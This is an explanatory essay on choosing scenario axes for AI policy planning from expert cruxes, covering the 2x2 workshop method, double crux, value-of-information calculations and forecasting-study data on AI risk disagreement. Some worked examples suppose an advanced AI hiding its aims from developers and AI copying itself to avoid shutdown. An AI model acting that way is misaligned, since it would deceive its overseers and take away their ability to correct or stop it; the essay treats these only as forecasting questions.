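# Choosing AI Scenario Axes from Expert Cruxes and Maps of Disagreement

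## Scenario axes, cruxes and the usual workshop method

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners describe several ways events might unfold and ask how a plan would fare in each. These scenarios usually differ along a few scenario axes, dimensions with two or more described positions, such as fast or slow progress in AI. Most organisations choose their axes in a workshop. The alternative is to find cruxes and build the axes from them. A crux is a question on which informed people disagree and whose answer would change their beliefs or decisions.

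### What a set of scenarios is for

*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that reduces 77 definitions of "scenario" to a systematic set of stories about the future that differ from one another, could plausibly happen, and concern the world outside the planning organisation. The set matters because planners learn mostly from the contrast between the stories. The stories leave out the planner's own choices because they are used to test those choices.

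The oil company Shell provided the standard example in 1972. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios with planning software, reconstructs that exercise from two drivers, which are factors that push the future one way or another. The drivers are whether OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, would keep acting together and whether the Middle East would stay at peace or go to war. Each has two outcomes, which gives four combinations. The paper develops two of them, on the grounds that an analyst would find the others less insightful. Under its criteria, a scenario must be plausible (it can happen) and internally consistent (its parts do not contradict one another).

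A forecast, by contrast, gives a best estimate or a probability for each outcome. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), most forecasting models project past trends through a fixed picture of how the system works, so they become less reliable over long periods as the system changes. A modeller can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low versions, but all of them share the same picture. Scenarios allow that picture to change. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell, thought their purpose was to bring up options that planners would otherwise have missed. However, nobody can score a scenario against what happened the way they can score a forecast, so it is hard to tell good axes from bad ones even afterwards.

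The choice of axes may matter more than usual for AI scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that a government preparing for AI emergencies has to plan for the full range of forecasts, not just the most likely one. The paper sorts a library of crisis scenarios by type of threat and finds about as much variation within types as between them. A planner therefore learns rather little from knowing the type of threat, and the paper concludes that the axes are the critical inputs.

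### The workshop, step by step

Wack drew his first two-by-two matrix in 1968, while working for Shell's French company. Its axes were the availability of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil regime. Accounts differ on who turned the matrix into a general method. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) credits Wack, while *Scenarios* (Schultz, Crews and Lum, 2012) credits the consultant Jay Ogilvy. Both agree that Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) made it popular. Bishop and colleagues list more than two dozen techniques for developing scenarios and regret that most practitioners know only this one. Public bodies also teach it, including the United Nations in UN Global Pulse's *2x2 Matrix*.

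The textbook version has eight stages. GO-Science fits them into two sessions:

1. **List the drivers.** Six or more people brainstorm what is driving change, under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings. They word each driver so that it has a direction: "sustained economic growth in China", for instance, and not "the economy".
2. **Rate them.** The group places each driver on a chart, with importance for the policy on one side and certainty of outcome on the other. Drivers that are important and fairly certain call for action now. The important and uncertain ones, or "critical uncertainties", go forward to the second session.
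3. **Keep two.** Participants bring at least ten critical uncertainties and describe each as a line between two opposite outcomes. They sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, so that the final pair will be independent of each other. Then everyone votes with sticky dots for the most significant line in each category. The facilitator's worksheet, GO-Science's *Scenarios* (2024), allows 45 to 60 minutes for this whole step.
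4. **Cross them.** The two winning lines make a square with four quadrants. Small groups move from one quadrant to the next, spending fifteen minutes on what work, politics or daily life would be like there, and then give each future a name. Somebody writes up the stories afterwards.

A GO-Science project on British society in 2050 crossed growth and technological progress with social cohesion and institutional trust. One of the resulting futures is called "Slow Lane Society".

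The last step works only if all four corners can happen. An AI planner who crossed speed of progress with investment in computing would probably find one corner nearly empty, because full-speed progress on very little investment is hard to imagine. The textbook remedy, which Roth and colleagues quote, is to merge the two drivers into one and take a third from the chart. The procedure allows only two axes, so the third driver can come in only as a substitute.

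### What speaks for the workshop, and what people doubt

A group starting from scratch has four named futures by the end of the two sessions, which together take less than six hours by GO-Science's timings. Bishop and colleagues think the method strikes the right balance between sophistication and ease of use for a professional audience. They rate its difficulty at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.3 for sensitivity analysis of a computer model.

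The workshop method also commits people to the result. GO-Science holds that futures work has more effect when decision-makers take part in it than when they receive a finished report, though it admits that the effect is hard to prove afterwards. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a practitioner's handbook, likewise reports that the work has much more influence when leaders stay in the room. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* also counts the group's diversity among the method's merits. A mixed group working through six headings will probably list some drivers that a panel of AI specialists would never mention.

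Chermack and Coons, two scenario scholars whom Roth and colleagues quote, fear that a process in which many people have equal input becomes "an exercise in regression toward the mean". Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, expect the standard procedure to produce plausible but not very surprising scenarios, because participants reason forward from familiar causes and from whatever is in the news. *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Scenario Development* (2024) finds that confirmation, availability and overconfidence biases can affect the scenarios, and attributes this partly to how researchers use the matrix and partly to the matrix itself. The study examines only the two-by-two method, so it doesn't show that other methods would avoid these biases. GO-Science also warns about groupthink and about participants who know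 too few drivers, which matters because participants can only vote for drivers that someone in the room has thought of.

Each end of an axis can combine several variables. In the sample axis in GO-Science's worksheet, one end is a short pandemic with decisive responses, fast vaccine development and no recurrence. The other end reverses all four, so a long pandemic with a fast vaccine has no obvious place on the axis. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* recommends three or four descriptors for each end because they lead to more interesting stories, but they also make the axis harder to measure. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* points out that practitioners also disagree about what the square means. Some treat an axis as a choice between two states and others treat it as a continuous scale, so two people can leave the same workshop with different ideas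 of what they chose.

The most serious problem for choosing axes, though, is that nobody can check the ratings. The chart has no unit for importance, and participants need not say how much the policy's results would change if a driver went one way rather than the other. A dot vote records how many votes each driver got, but not the reasons for them. No surviving notes explain why Wack picked his two variables in 1968, and many workshops since have left little more. A later reader cannot tell whether another group would have chosen the same pair.

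Bishop and colleagues call it almost impossible to characterise the future's uncertainties fully with only two dimensions. But more dimensions soon become unmanageable. Five dimensions with three positions each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Any method of choosing axes, including one that starts from disagreements, has to discard most candidates.

### What a crux is

The term "crux" comes from a conversation technique. In 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, published an account of "double crux", a procedure for two people who disagree. Suppose one thinks schools should require uniforms and the other thinks they shouldn't. They look for a second statement they disagree on, one so important to both that either would change sides on uniforms if they changed sides on it. The statement might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to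 judge each other by their clothes.

To find such a statement, the two first restate their disagreement in concrete terms. Each then lists reasons alone, to avoid anchoring on the other's, and they compare lists. Finally, they imagine the candidate statement being true, then false, and ask whether their view of uniforms would change. This check removes reasons that people offer in argument but that their belief does not depend on. The two have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether the "if" part is true.

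A crux for one person needs only half of this. It is a question whose answer would change that person's view of some larger question, called the ultimate question. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, counts it as a disagreement when one person thinks something 60% likely and another 90%, so a crux may shift a probability without reversing anyone's view. Because cruxes can be large or small, they are worth measuring.

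Suppose the ultimate question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. One person puts the probability at 20% and another at 1%. The first doubts that developers will ever be able to tell when an advanced model is hiding its aims, and the second is fairly sure that they will. If the first would lower their estimate to 3% on learning that detection works, and the second would raise theirs to 15% on learning that it does not, then detection is a crux for both. They may also disagree about how much money AI companies will earn in 2035, but this is not a crux if learning the figure would change neither person's estimate of catastrophe.

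CFAR concedes that a person may have no single crux, but instead about eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough. One answer would not change that person's mind, although several together might. Sabien also describes the technique as preliminary and says it had not yet been formally studied. The rest of the method uses only the definition of a crux, which does not depend on whether double crux conversations succeed.

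### Uncertain, disputed, relevant

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "crux" to forecasts written by language models. A question is a crux only if the forecasts disagree on it and a different answer could have changed the conclusion. If every forecast of an airline's bankruptcy assumes the same thing about its cash, cash is not a crux among those forecasts, even if the airline's survival depends on it.

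Importance, dispute and uncertainty are therefore three separate properties. For example, a government might be deciding whether to require safety tests before a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

Whether AI companies will release an odd or an even number of models in 2028 is uncertain, but every informed person would put the odds at about fifty-fifty, and the government would act the same either way.

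Some people are sure that language models really understand what they write and others are sure that they do not, so the question is disputed even though neither side feels uncertain. The government can decide on the tests without answering it, because the tests measure what a model does.

Everyone agrees that a company cannot recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them, so the question is neither uncertain nor disputed. It is still highly relevant, because if recall were possible, the government could wait for trouble and then order a recall. Facts of this kind belong in every scenario as common ground.

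The workshop chart plots importance and uncertainty, but not disagreement. If ten people all give an event a 50% chance, their average is the same as if five said 5% and five said 95%. A facilitator could put both cases at the uncertain end of the chart. In the second case, though, at least half the group is badly wrong about the odds, and somebody may know something the others don't. Asking them for their cruxes could reveal it.

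A search for disagreement has the opposite weakness, because it can miss important questions that experts are equally unsure about. Everyone might be equally unsure whether a war will cut off the supply of AI chips, for example, and such a war could still ruin a plan. The workshop method would include that question, but a method that starts from cruxes needs some other way to find questions like it.

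The workshop's own results are also weak on relevance. *Does the intuitive logics method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, 2013) concludes that the standard method serves to deepen understanding and challenge conventional thinking, but does not directly address how to improve decisions. Only one of the extensions it reviews does so, by scoring each option against the organisation's objectives.

To build axes from disagreement, planners therefore start with the decision. They then measure how far each crux would move people's beliefs, and collect cruxes from opposed experts, written arguments and language models, considering who the experts are and how soon their questions will resolve. Influence diagrams show how the cruxes depend on one another, and sensitivity analysis and scenario discovery test which uncertainties drive a model's results or make a policy fail. Planners can only then cut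 the list down to a few axes and compare them with a workshop's choice.

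## Starting from the decision: when a disagreement matters

A planner cannot tell whether a disagreement matters without knowing what decision it could affect. So before looking for cruxes, the planner should write down who has to choose, by when, and from which options, and what outcome the choice is meant to improve. For example, "Should the government worry about AI?" is too vague, but "Should the agency require licences for the most advanced AI models this year, or wait?" is specific enough once the agency has also decided what it wants to prevent.

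### How the outcome changes the cruxes

The ranking of policies can depend on which outcome is measured, as an exercise from the COVID-19 pandemic shows. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 modelling groups to compare four policies for a US county of about 100,000 people. The county could keep nonessential workplaces closed for six months, reopen them all immediately, or reopen at one of two points in between. Staying closed ranked best and immediate reopening worst on infections, deaths and peak hospital numbers, but the order reversed on the number of days that workplaces stayed closed. Even with every dispute about the virus settled, an official would still have needed to decide how to weigh health against work before choosing a policy.

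The exercise also revealed a disagreement that was only about wording. In the first round, the groups gave widely varying figures for days closed, even for the policy of staying closed throughout, partly because they started counting from different dates. Their figures matched after a discussion, but anyone looking for cruxes before then would have mistaken this difference for one.

For AI, the choice of outcome changes both the size of the disagreement and what it is about. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a top record in forecasting tournaments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), report these median answers:

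| Outcome | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

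Many skeptics argued that killing everyone is very hard, so progress in lethal technology is a natural crux for disagreements about extinction. US economic growth is not a crux, because learning that it had averaged 4% a year or more up to 2030 would not have changed the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group. For a labour ministry worried about economic disruption, though, growth is close to the outcome itself, and the cruxes would probably be how quickly firms adopt AI and which jobs it replaces.

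Loss of human control raises different questions, because people could lose control without anybody dying. The skeptics attributed their late date partly to a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need humans and partly to slow progress in machines' physical abilities. Robotics could therefore be a crux for loss of control even among people who agree about lethal technology.

### What an answer is worth

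The decision value of information is how much learning an answer before choosing is expected to improve the outcome. The value of information for beliefs, by contrast, counts a change of mind even when the choice stays the same. Health economists use the decision value to judge whether a treatment needs more research before a health service adopts it.

*Value of Information* (2017), a paper on planning medical research, defines it in terms of losses. Let a stand for an option, θ for everything uncertain, and E for an average weighted by probability. A planner who learns nothing more picks the option with the lowest expected loss. A planner who could learn everything first would pick the best option for each possible state of the world. The difference is the value of perfect information about everything:

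**minₐ E[loss(a, θ)] − E[minₐ loss(a, θ)]**

The two terms differ only in their order. In the first the planner chooses and then the world turns out one way or another, while in the second the planner sees how the world turns out and then chooses. For a single question φ, the planner learns φ but remains uncertain about the rest:

**minₐ E[loss(a, θ)] − E[minₐ E[loss(a, θ) | φ]]**

Neither value can fall below zero, since the planner can always ignore the answer. No research can be worth more than the value of learning everything. If losses are measured in money, that value is the most a decision-maker should pay for perfect information, as *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) points out. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) adds that the formulas assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares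 only about the average result, and that a finding has value if it changes which option is best.

### The licensing example

Suppose an agency must choose between licensing advanced AI models early (L) and waiting (W). Its experts disagree about two questions:

- **Question A:** is AI progress fast? Some experts put the chance at 10% and others at 80%.
- **Question B:** will warning signs come before serious harm? Some say 40% and others 60%.

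The table gives the losses, in arbitrary units, if progress is slow. Fast progress adds 50 to every figure.

| | Warning signs come first | No warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| License early (L) | 30 | 40 |
| Wait (W) | 10 | 100 |

The experts are 70 percentage points apart on A and only 20 apart on B, so a planner looking for the largest dispute would choose speed of progress as an axis.

Suppose the probability of B is 50%. With slow progress, licensing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35, and waiting has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. Fast progress adds 50 to both losses, so an expert who gives it a 10% chance expects losses of 40 and 60, and an expert who gives it an 80% chance expects 75 and 95. Both prefer licensing by 20 units. Learning the truth about A would not change the choice, because licensing has the lower expected loss whether progress is slow (35 against 55) or fast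 (85 against 105), so the decision value of A is zero. The agency may care a great deal about the extra 50 units, but neither option reduces them.

Now suppose the agency could learn B first. If warning signs will come, it waits and loses 10. If they will not, it licenses and loses 40. At even odds the expected loss is 25 instead of 35, so B has a decision value of 10. (Fast progress would raise both totals equally and leave the difference at 10.)

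The choice depends on B. If p is the probability of warning signs, the expected loss is 40 − 10p from licensing and 100 − 90p from waiting. The two are equal at p = 0.75, so the agency should wait only if it thinks warning signs are more than 75% likely. Learning B is worth 8 at the lower expert estimate and 12 at the higher one. Its value peaks at 15 when p is 0.75, because the agency then has no reason to prefer either option without knowing B.

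Both experts on B give probabilities below 75%, so both would license, and the agency would gain nothing by finding out which of them has the better estimate. It needs the answer itself, or strong evidence about it. Suppose a study of past accidents would give the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. If the agency starts from even odds, a finding that warnings will come would raise the probability to 70%. That is still too low to justify waiting, so the study is worthless for this decision. A study that was right 80% of the time would be worth 2 units.

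A's value of zero depends on assumptions that a planner should check, including that speed doesn't affect the chance of warning signs. If that chance were 20% under fast progress and 80% under slow progress, with even odds on speed, learning that progress was slow would make waiting the better choice (28 against 32). A would then be worth 2 units.

The list of options matters more. Suppose the agency has decided to license and can now pay 20 for an emergency team that would cancel the extra loss from fast progress. The team is worth hiring if fast progress is more than 40% likely. The experts at 10% and 80% now disagree about whether to hire it, and learning A is worth 10 at even odds.

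### Large disputes in real decisions

The COVID-19 exercise produced a result close to the licensing one. The 17 models (one group supplied two) gave very different numbers of infections under immediate reopening, but it was the worst policy for infections in all of them. Shea and colleagues had not expected the rankings to agree so well. The models differed somewhat on which policy was most likely to prevent a second outbreak, but an official who cared about infections could have rejected immediate reopening without finding out which model's numbers were right.

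This does not happen every time. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* uses a large set of published models to compare ways of fighting the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The best intervention depended on the disease model, on how well each intervention worked and on the budget. Resolving the uncertainty could have reduced the expected number of cases by more than half. The size of a disagreement, large or small, is a poor guide to whether it matters to the decision, so somebody has to compare the options under each answer.

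Planners can also do this for whole scenarios. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response* calculates how much it would be worth to investigate each scenario before acting, using intensive-care planning at the start of COVID-19. Under a prior belief that the outbreak will be severe, investigating several of the scenarios is worth nothing, and in most of these the uncertain quantities take low values. Investigating others is worth fewer than four intensive-care beds. Axes that spread their scenarios over these cases would give the hospital managers little to act on.

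### Does a 1% risk call for the same policy as a 25% risk?

One skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute study argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". If so, much of the dispute over the probability of catastrophe is like question A, and planners could leave it off their axes.

The claim is easiest to test on a single measure that a government either adopts or does not. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost H, and the measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk. The measure is worth adopting when p × r × H is greater than C, which means p is greater than C / (r × H). Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a testing rule would remove a tenth of the risk. If the rule costs 0.5 units, the threshold is 0.5%, so people who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and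 at 25% should both support it. If it costs 10 units, the threshold is 10% and they should disagree.

The skeptic is therefore right about measures that cost little for the protection they give, of which there may be many. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks. A 1% risk may well be enough to justify doing more than we do now.

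How much more to spend depends on the size of the risk. Jones models a one-time extinction risk from AI that arrives after ten years and works out the best share of GDP to spend each year on reducing it. The share is zero for a risk of about 0.1%, 8.3% for 0.5%, 15.8% for 1%, and 23.2% for 2%.

Spending nothing is best when the product of three numbers is less than one: the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on it, the number of years the spending lasts, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were a tenth as large, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. The product would also be below one at the skeptic group's median risk of 0.12%, even if all of that risk fell within the ten years. Nobody knows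 how effective the spending would be, so the exact shares deserve little trust, but the best budget clearly depends on the size of the risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch AI far more capable than humans, counting only the life expectancy of people already alive. If success would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching now beats never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. On that comparison, the skeptic is right that risks of 1% and 25% call for the same policy, but presumably had a policy other than launching now in mind.

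Once delay is an option, the answer depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. In the main table of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by 1% of its current level a year, it is best to launch at once whether the risk starts at 1% or 20%. If it falls by 50% a year, launching at once is still best when the risk starts at 1%, but waiting 2.6 years is best when it starts at 20%. The answer also depends on the outcome being valued. Bostrom cites earlier work in which very long delays can be best for someone who also counts the lives of future generations.

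### Users with many decisions, or none

People who use scenarios often have no single decision to make. A government may publish one set of AI scenarios for twenty departments, and some of the choices they will face in 2030 do not exist yet. Axes built around one licensing decision would be of little use to most of those departments. Wack's aim at Shell was to bring out new options, which a calculation over a fixed list cannot do.

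A reasonable reply is to test each possible axis against a list of typical decisions, such as whether to license models, how much to spend on safety research, whether to build emergency capacity and when to start retraining workers. Each decision needs its own options and outcome. For each candidate question, the planner marks the decisions whose best option would change with the answer. A question that affects several decisions is a good candidate for an axis, and so is one that affects a single decision with very high stakes. Speed of progress would not be a candidate if the list held only the choice between licensing and waiting, but it would be one if the list also included the emergency team.

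Most planners will not have loss figures for every entry, but they can start with a rough judgement of "yes", "no" or "unsure". Where a model exists, they can later use simulation to search for conditions under which a policy fails. Users with different aims can also share one analysis. The COVID-19 exercise, for example, compared the same four policies on five outcomes.

Choosing which decisions to list still takes judgement. If nobody thinks to include a decision, its cruxes will probably be missing too, so the departments that will use the scenarios should help write the list and add options as they come up. Readers who only want to understand the debate about AI have no losses to compare, so a better measure for them is how much the answer to a disputed question would change what they believe.

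## Measuring how much a crux would change beliefs

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures of how much a crux would change beliefs in their study of AI skeptics and people concerned about AI. The value of information (VOI) measures how much uncertainty about the ultimate question one person can expect to lose by learning the answer to the crux. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer is likely to narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. Both require only a few probabilities from each person, which planners can collect in a survey.

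### Uncertainty before and after an answer

Let U stand for "yes" to the ultimate question and C for "yes" to the crux. If someone gives U a probability p, the usual measure of their uncertainty is its entropy:

**H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)**

Here −log p is how surprised they would be if U happened, and −log(1 − p) is how surprised they would be if it didn't, so H(p) is the surprise they should expect on average. It is zero if they put the probability of U at 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%.

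Now let c be the probability they give to C, p₁ their estimate of U if they learn that the answer is yes, and p₀ their estimate if it is no. VOI is their present entropy minus the entropy they expect to have afterwards:

**VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]**

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *CruxBench*, a test of how well language models find cruxes. They note that VOI equals the mutual information between U and C, because the expression in square brackets is the average uncertainty about U that remains after learning whether C happens. Mutual information compares the probability of each combination (both happen, neither does, or only one does) with what it would be if U and C were unrelated. VOI is zero if they are unrelated, and it is never negative.

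VOI can also be built up from the two possible changes of mind. Let D(r, p) be what a forecaster at p would expect to gain by moving to r, if r is the right probability. The gain is in log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

**D(r, p) = r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log[(1 − r)/(1 − p)]**

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI is c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p), which equals the result of the entropy formula if p is the weighted average of p₁ and p₀.

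### A worked example

Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for only three numbers per crux: P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the probability of U if C happens. The fourth, P(U|not C), follows from these. Today's estimate has to be the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, so:

**P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]**

In their example, Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it does not must then be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, her entropies are:

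| | Alice's estimate of U | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 0.2173 |
| After a yes (35% likely) | 28% | 0.2575 |
| After a no (65% likely) | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

The expected entropy after an answer is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128, so the VOI is 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045. An answer would reduce Alice's uncertainty on average, but a yes would leave her less certain than she is today, because 28% is closer to 50% than her current forecast.

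Calculating P(U|not C) from the other three numbers avoids having to ask for it, but it can magnify small errors when the crux is likely. Suppose someone puts the probability of U at 20% and that of the crux, C, at 80%. If they say that C would raise their estimate of U to 22%, the formula gives 12% for P(U|not C), but if they say 24%, it gives 4%.

Some sets of answers are impossible, such as giving U 1%, C 10% and U given C 50%. The last two answers imply that U is at least 5% likely, so the formula gives a negative probability. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise answers like this. Of the 647 sets of answers, they dropped six that remained incoherent and another seven in which P(U|not C) came out at exactly 0% or 100%, which they took to be mistakes.

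The alternative is to ask for P(U|not C) as well. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* does this and treats any inconsistency as information. In its example, an expert first puts U at 10%, then thinks through both answers to a related question and finds that they imply 13%. This is a good way to improve the estimate, but it can distort the score. If the expert said 13% for both answers, the formula would give a VOI of 0.002 for a crux whose answer makes no difference, because it would be measuring the effect of thinking about the question. The expert should therefore revise P(U) to 13% before anyone calculates the VOI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for these scores, has separate functions for people who gave three numbers and those who gave four.

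### Units and percent of maximum

VOI depends on the base of the logarithm, so two scores are comparable only when they use the same base. Rosenberg and colleagues use base 10 and Dai and colleagues use base 2, which makes every score 3.32 times as large. Alice's 0.0045 becomes 0.015 in base 2. The difference is easy to miss because results can be mislabelled. The sample code in *The promise of conditional forecasting* labels its results "bits", the unit for base 2, but calculates them in base 10.

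Percent of maximum (POM) avoids the problem by dividing a question's VOI by the VOI of the most informative question possible. Any answer to that question would settle U and leave no entropy, so its VOI is H(p). Alice's POM is 0.0045 / 0.2173, or about 2%, whatever the base of the logarithm.

The maximum varies a great deal between people: it is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. An oracle that revealed the truth about U would therefore give the second person less information, on average, than Alice gets from her one modest crux, because it would almost certainly confirm what they already think. How far they can expect to move is also limited, because today's estimate must equal the average of later ones. Someone at 0.1% would be inconsistent if they gave more than a 10% chance to a future in which they have reached 1%.

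POM makes it possible to compare such people. Rosenberg and colleagues describe one person whose forecast would move from 25% to 6.2% if a crux happened and to 29.7% if it did not, and another whose forecast would move from 1% to 3.37% if a crux happened and to 0.41% if it did not. Each thinks their crux is 20% likely. The first crux has a POM of about 5% and the second about 9%, although the second has less than a fifth of the VOI.

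The stated reason for using logarithms was that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But plain VOI still gives the second change more weight, 0.0015 compared with 0.0002 for the first. The order reverses only when VOI is expressed as a share of each person's maximum (POM), which is 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. Planners who agree that changes in small probabilities often matter more should rank cruxes by POM.

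### Scoring a crux for two people

VOD starts from the distance between two people's estimates of U, a and b. It adds what the first would gain by switching to the second's estimate if the second is right, and the reverse. The sum D(a, b) + D(b, a) simplifies to:

**J(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]**

VOD is the distance now minus the distance they can expect after the answer:

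**VOD = J(a, b) − [c × J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × J(a₀, b₀)]**

The subscripts mean the same as before. The two people usually disagree about the probability of c as well, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine their estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A crux with a positive VOD is convergent, meaning it is expected to bring the two people closer together, and a crux with a negative VOD is divergent. VOD cannot exceed J(a, b), which it reaches when the crux would remove the disagreement whichever way it turned out, so POM for a pair is VOD divided by J(a, b).

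In the study's example of a nearly perfect convergent crux, one person, here called Ben, puts extinction from AI at 1% and another, Clara, puts it at 40%. Both think that "transformative" growth from AI by 2030 would very probably be followed by extinction, and both see little danger without it:

| | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 1% | 40% |
| Transformative growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
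| Extinction if growth happens | 90% | 90% |
| Extinction if it does not | 0.1% | 0.7% |

1. The distance today is 0.39 × 1.82 = 0.710.
2. If growth happens, both are at 90% and the distance is zero. If it does not, the distance is 0.005.
3. Ben's odds on growth are 0.0101 and Clara's are 0.786. The geometric mean is 0.089, which corresponds to a probability of 8.2%.
4. VOD is 0.710 − (0.082 × 0 + 0.918 × 0.005) = 0.705, or 99.3% of the maximum.

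Ben and Clara's whole dispute is about whether the growth will come. The combined forecast makes it far more likely that it won't, and in that case Clara would lower her estimate almost to Ben's, so they would probably not settle midway between their current estimates.

When two people agree on how likely a crux is, but learning the answer would change only one person's forecast, VOD can't be positive. Suppose Dan is at 1% and nothing about self-copying AI would change his mind. If he gives Alice's crux the same 35% chance that she does, the VOD is −0.006, which is slightly divergent.

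If Dan thinks the crux is only 5% likely, however, VOD rises to +0.044 and the same question becomes convergent, even though what each person would believe about U after a yes or a no hasn't changed. VOD rises because the combined probability of a yes drops to 14%, which puts more weight on the outcome in which Alice moves toward Dan. Neither of them holds that 14% probability, and Alice, using her own 35%, would still expect the two of them to disagree more after the answer. Before calling a crux convergent, a planner should check that VOD has the same sign under each person's own probability.

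Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much each side expects the other to learn, by combining one side's probability for the crux with how much the other side would change its mind. Ben's VOI for the growth question is 0.019 using his own probability of growth and 0.73 using Clara's, which is 44%. Clara therefore expects Ben to learn about 38 times as much from the answer as he expects to. They suggest that a gap like this is an opportunity for a bet.

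### Red flags and green flags

Some people use "crux" for any event that would change their mind a lot, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would raise a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a green flag if it would lower that estimate. One red flag for the skeptics was a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030. It would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave it a median chance of only 0.25%. A green flag for the concerned group was a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims. It would cut their median estimate from 25% to 2%, but they thought it only 5% likely.

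Suppose Alice also considers two other questions, a disaster and a law:

| Question, by 2030 | Chance of yes | Estimate of U if yes / no | VOI | Average change | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 35% | 28% / 15.7% | 0.0045 | 5.6 points | 1.6 |
| AI causes a disaster with mass deaths | 1% | 80% / 19.4% | 0.0037 | 1.2 points | 16 |
| A law requires safety tests | 50% | 22% / 18% | 0.0005 | 2.0 points | 1.1 |

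The disaster would quadruple her estimate, but it has a lower VOI than a crux that would raise it by eight points.

A scenario planner should generally take axes from the high-VOI questions. If the disaster were an axis, half the scenarios would include an event that Alice thinks is only 1% likely. The other half would barely differ from what she already expects, since the absence of a disaster only moves her forecast from 20% to 19.4%. Both answers to the self-copying question are plausible, and either would change her view.

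Scenarios are partly meant to bring up what planners would otherwise miss, and a rare event can dominate a decision if the losses are large enough. These are reasons to test the plan against a separate scenario about the red flag, but they don't require building the other scenarios around it.

The planner also has to check for whom an event is a red flag. Transformative growth is a red flag for Ben, who thinks it is 1% likely, while Clara puts it at 44%. It would still make a good axis because people disagree about how likely it is. Even for Ben it has a POM of 80%, since nearly all of the small extinction risk he estimates depends on it. An event that everyone thinks is very unlikely is a weaker candidate.

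Flags can also serve as signposts, observable events that indicate which scenario the world is moving toward. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to pair scenarios with clusters of forecasting questions that give early signs of which scenario is emerging. A red flag belongs in such a cluster as an alarm, but the planner will usually learn very little from it alone, so the cluster also needs high-VOI questions.

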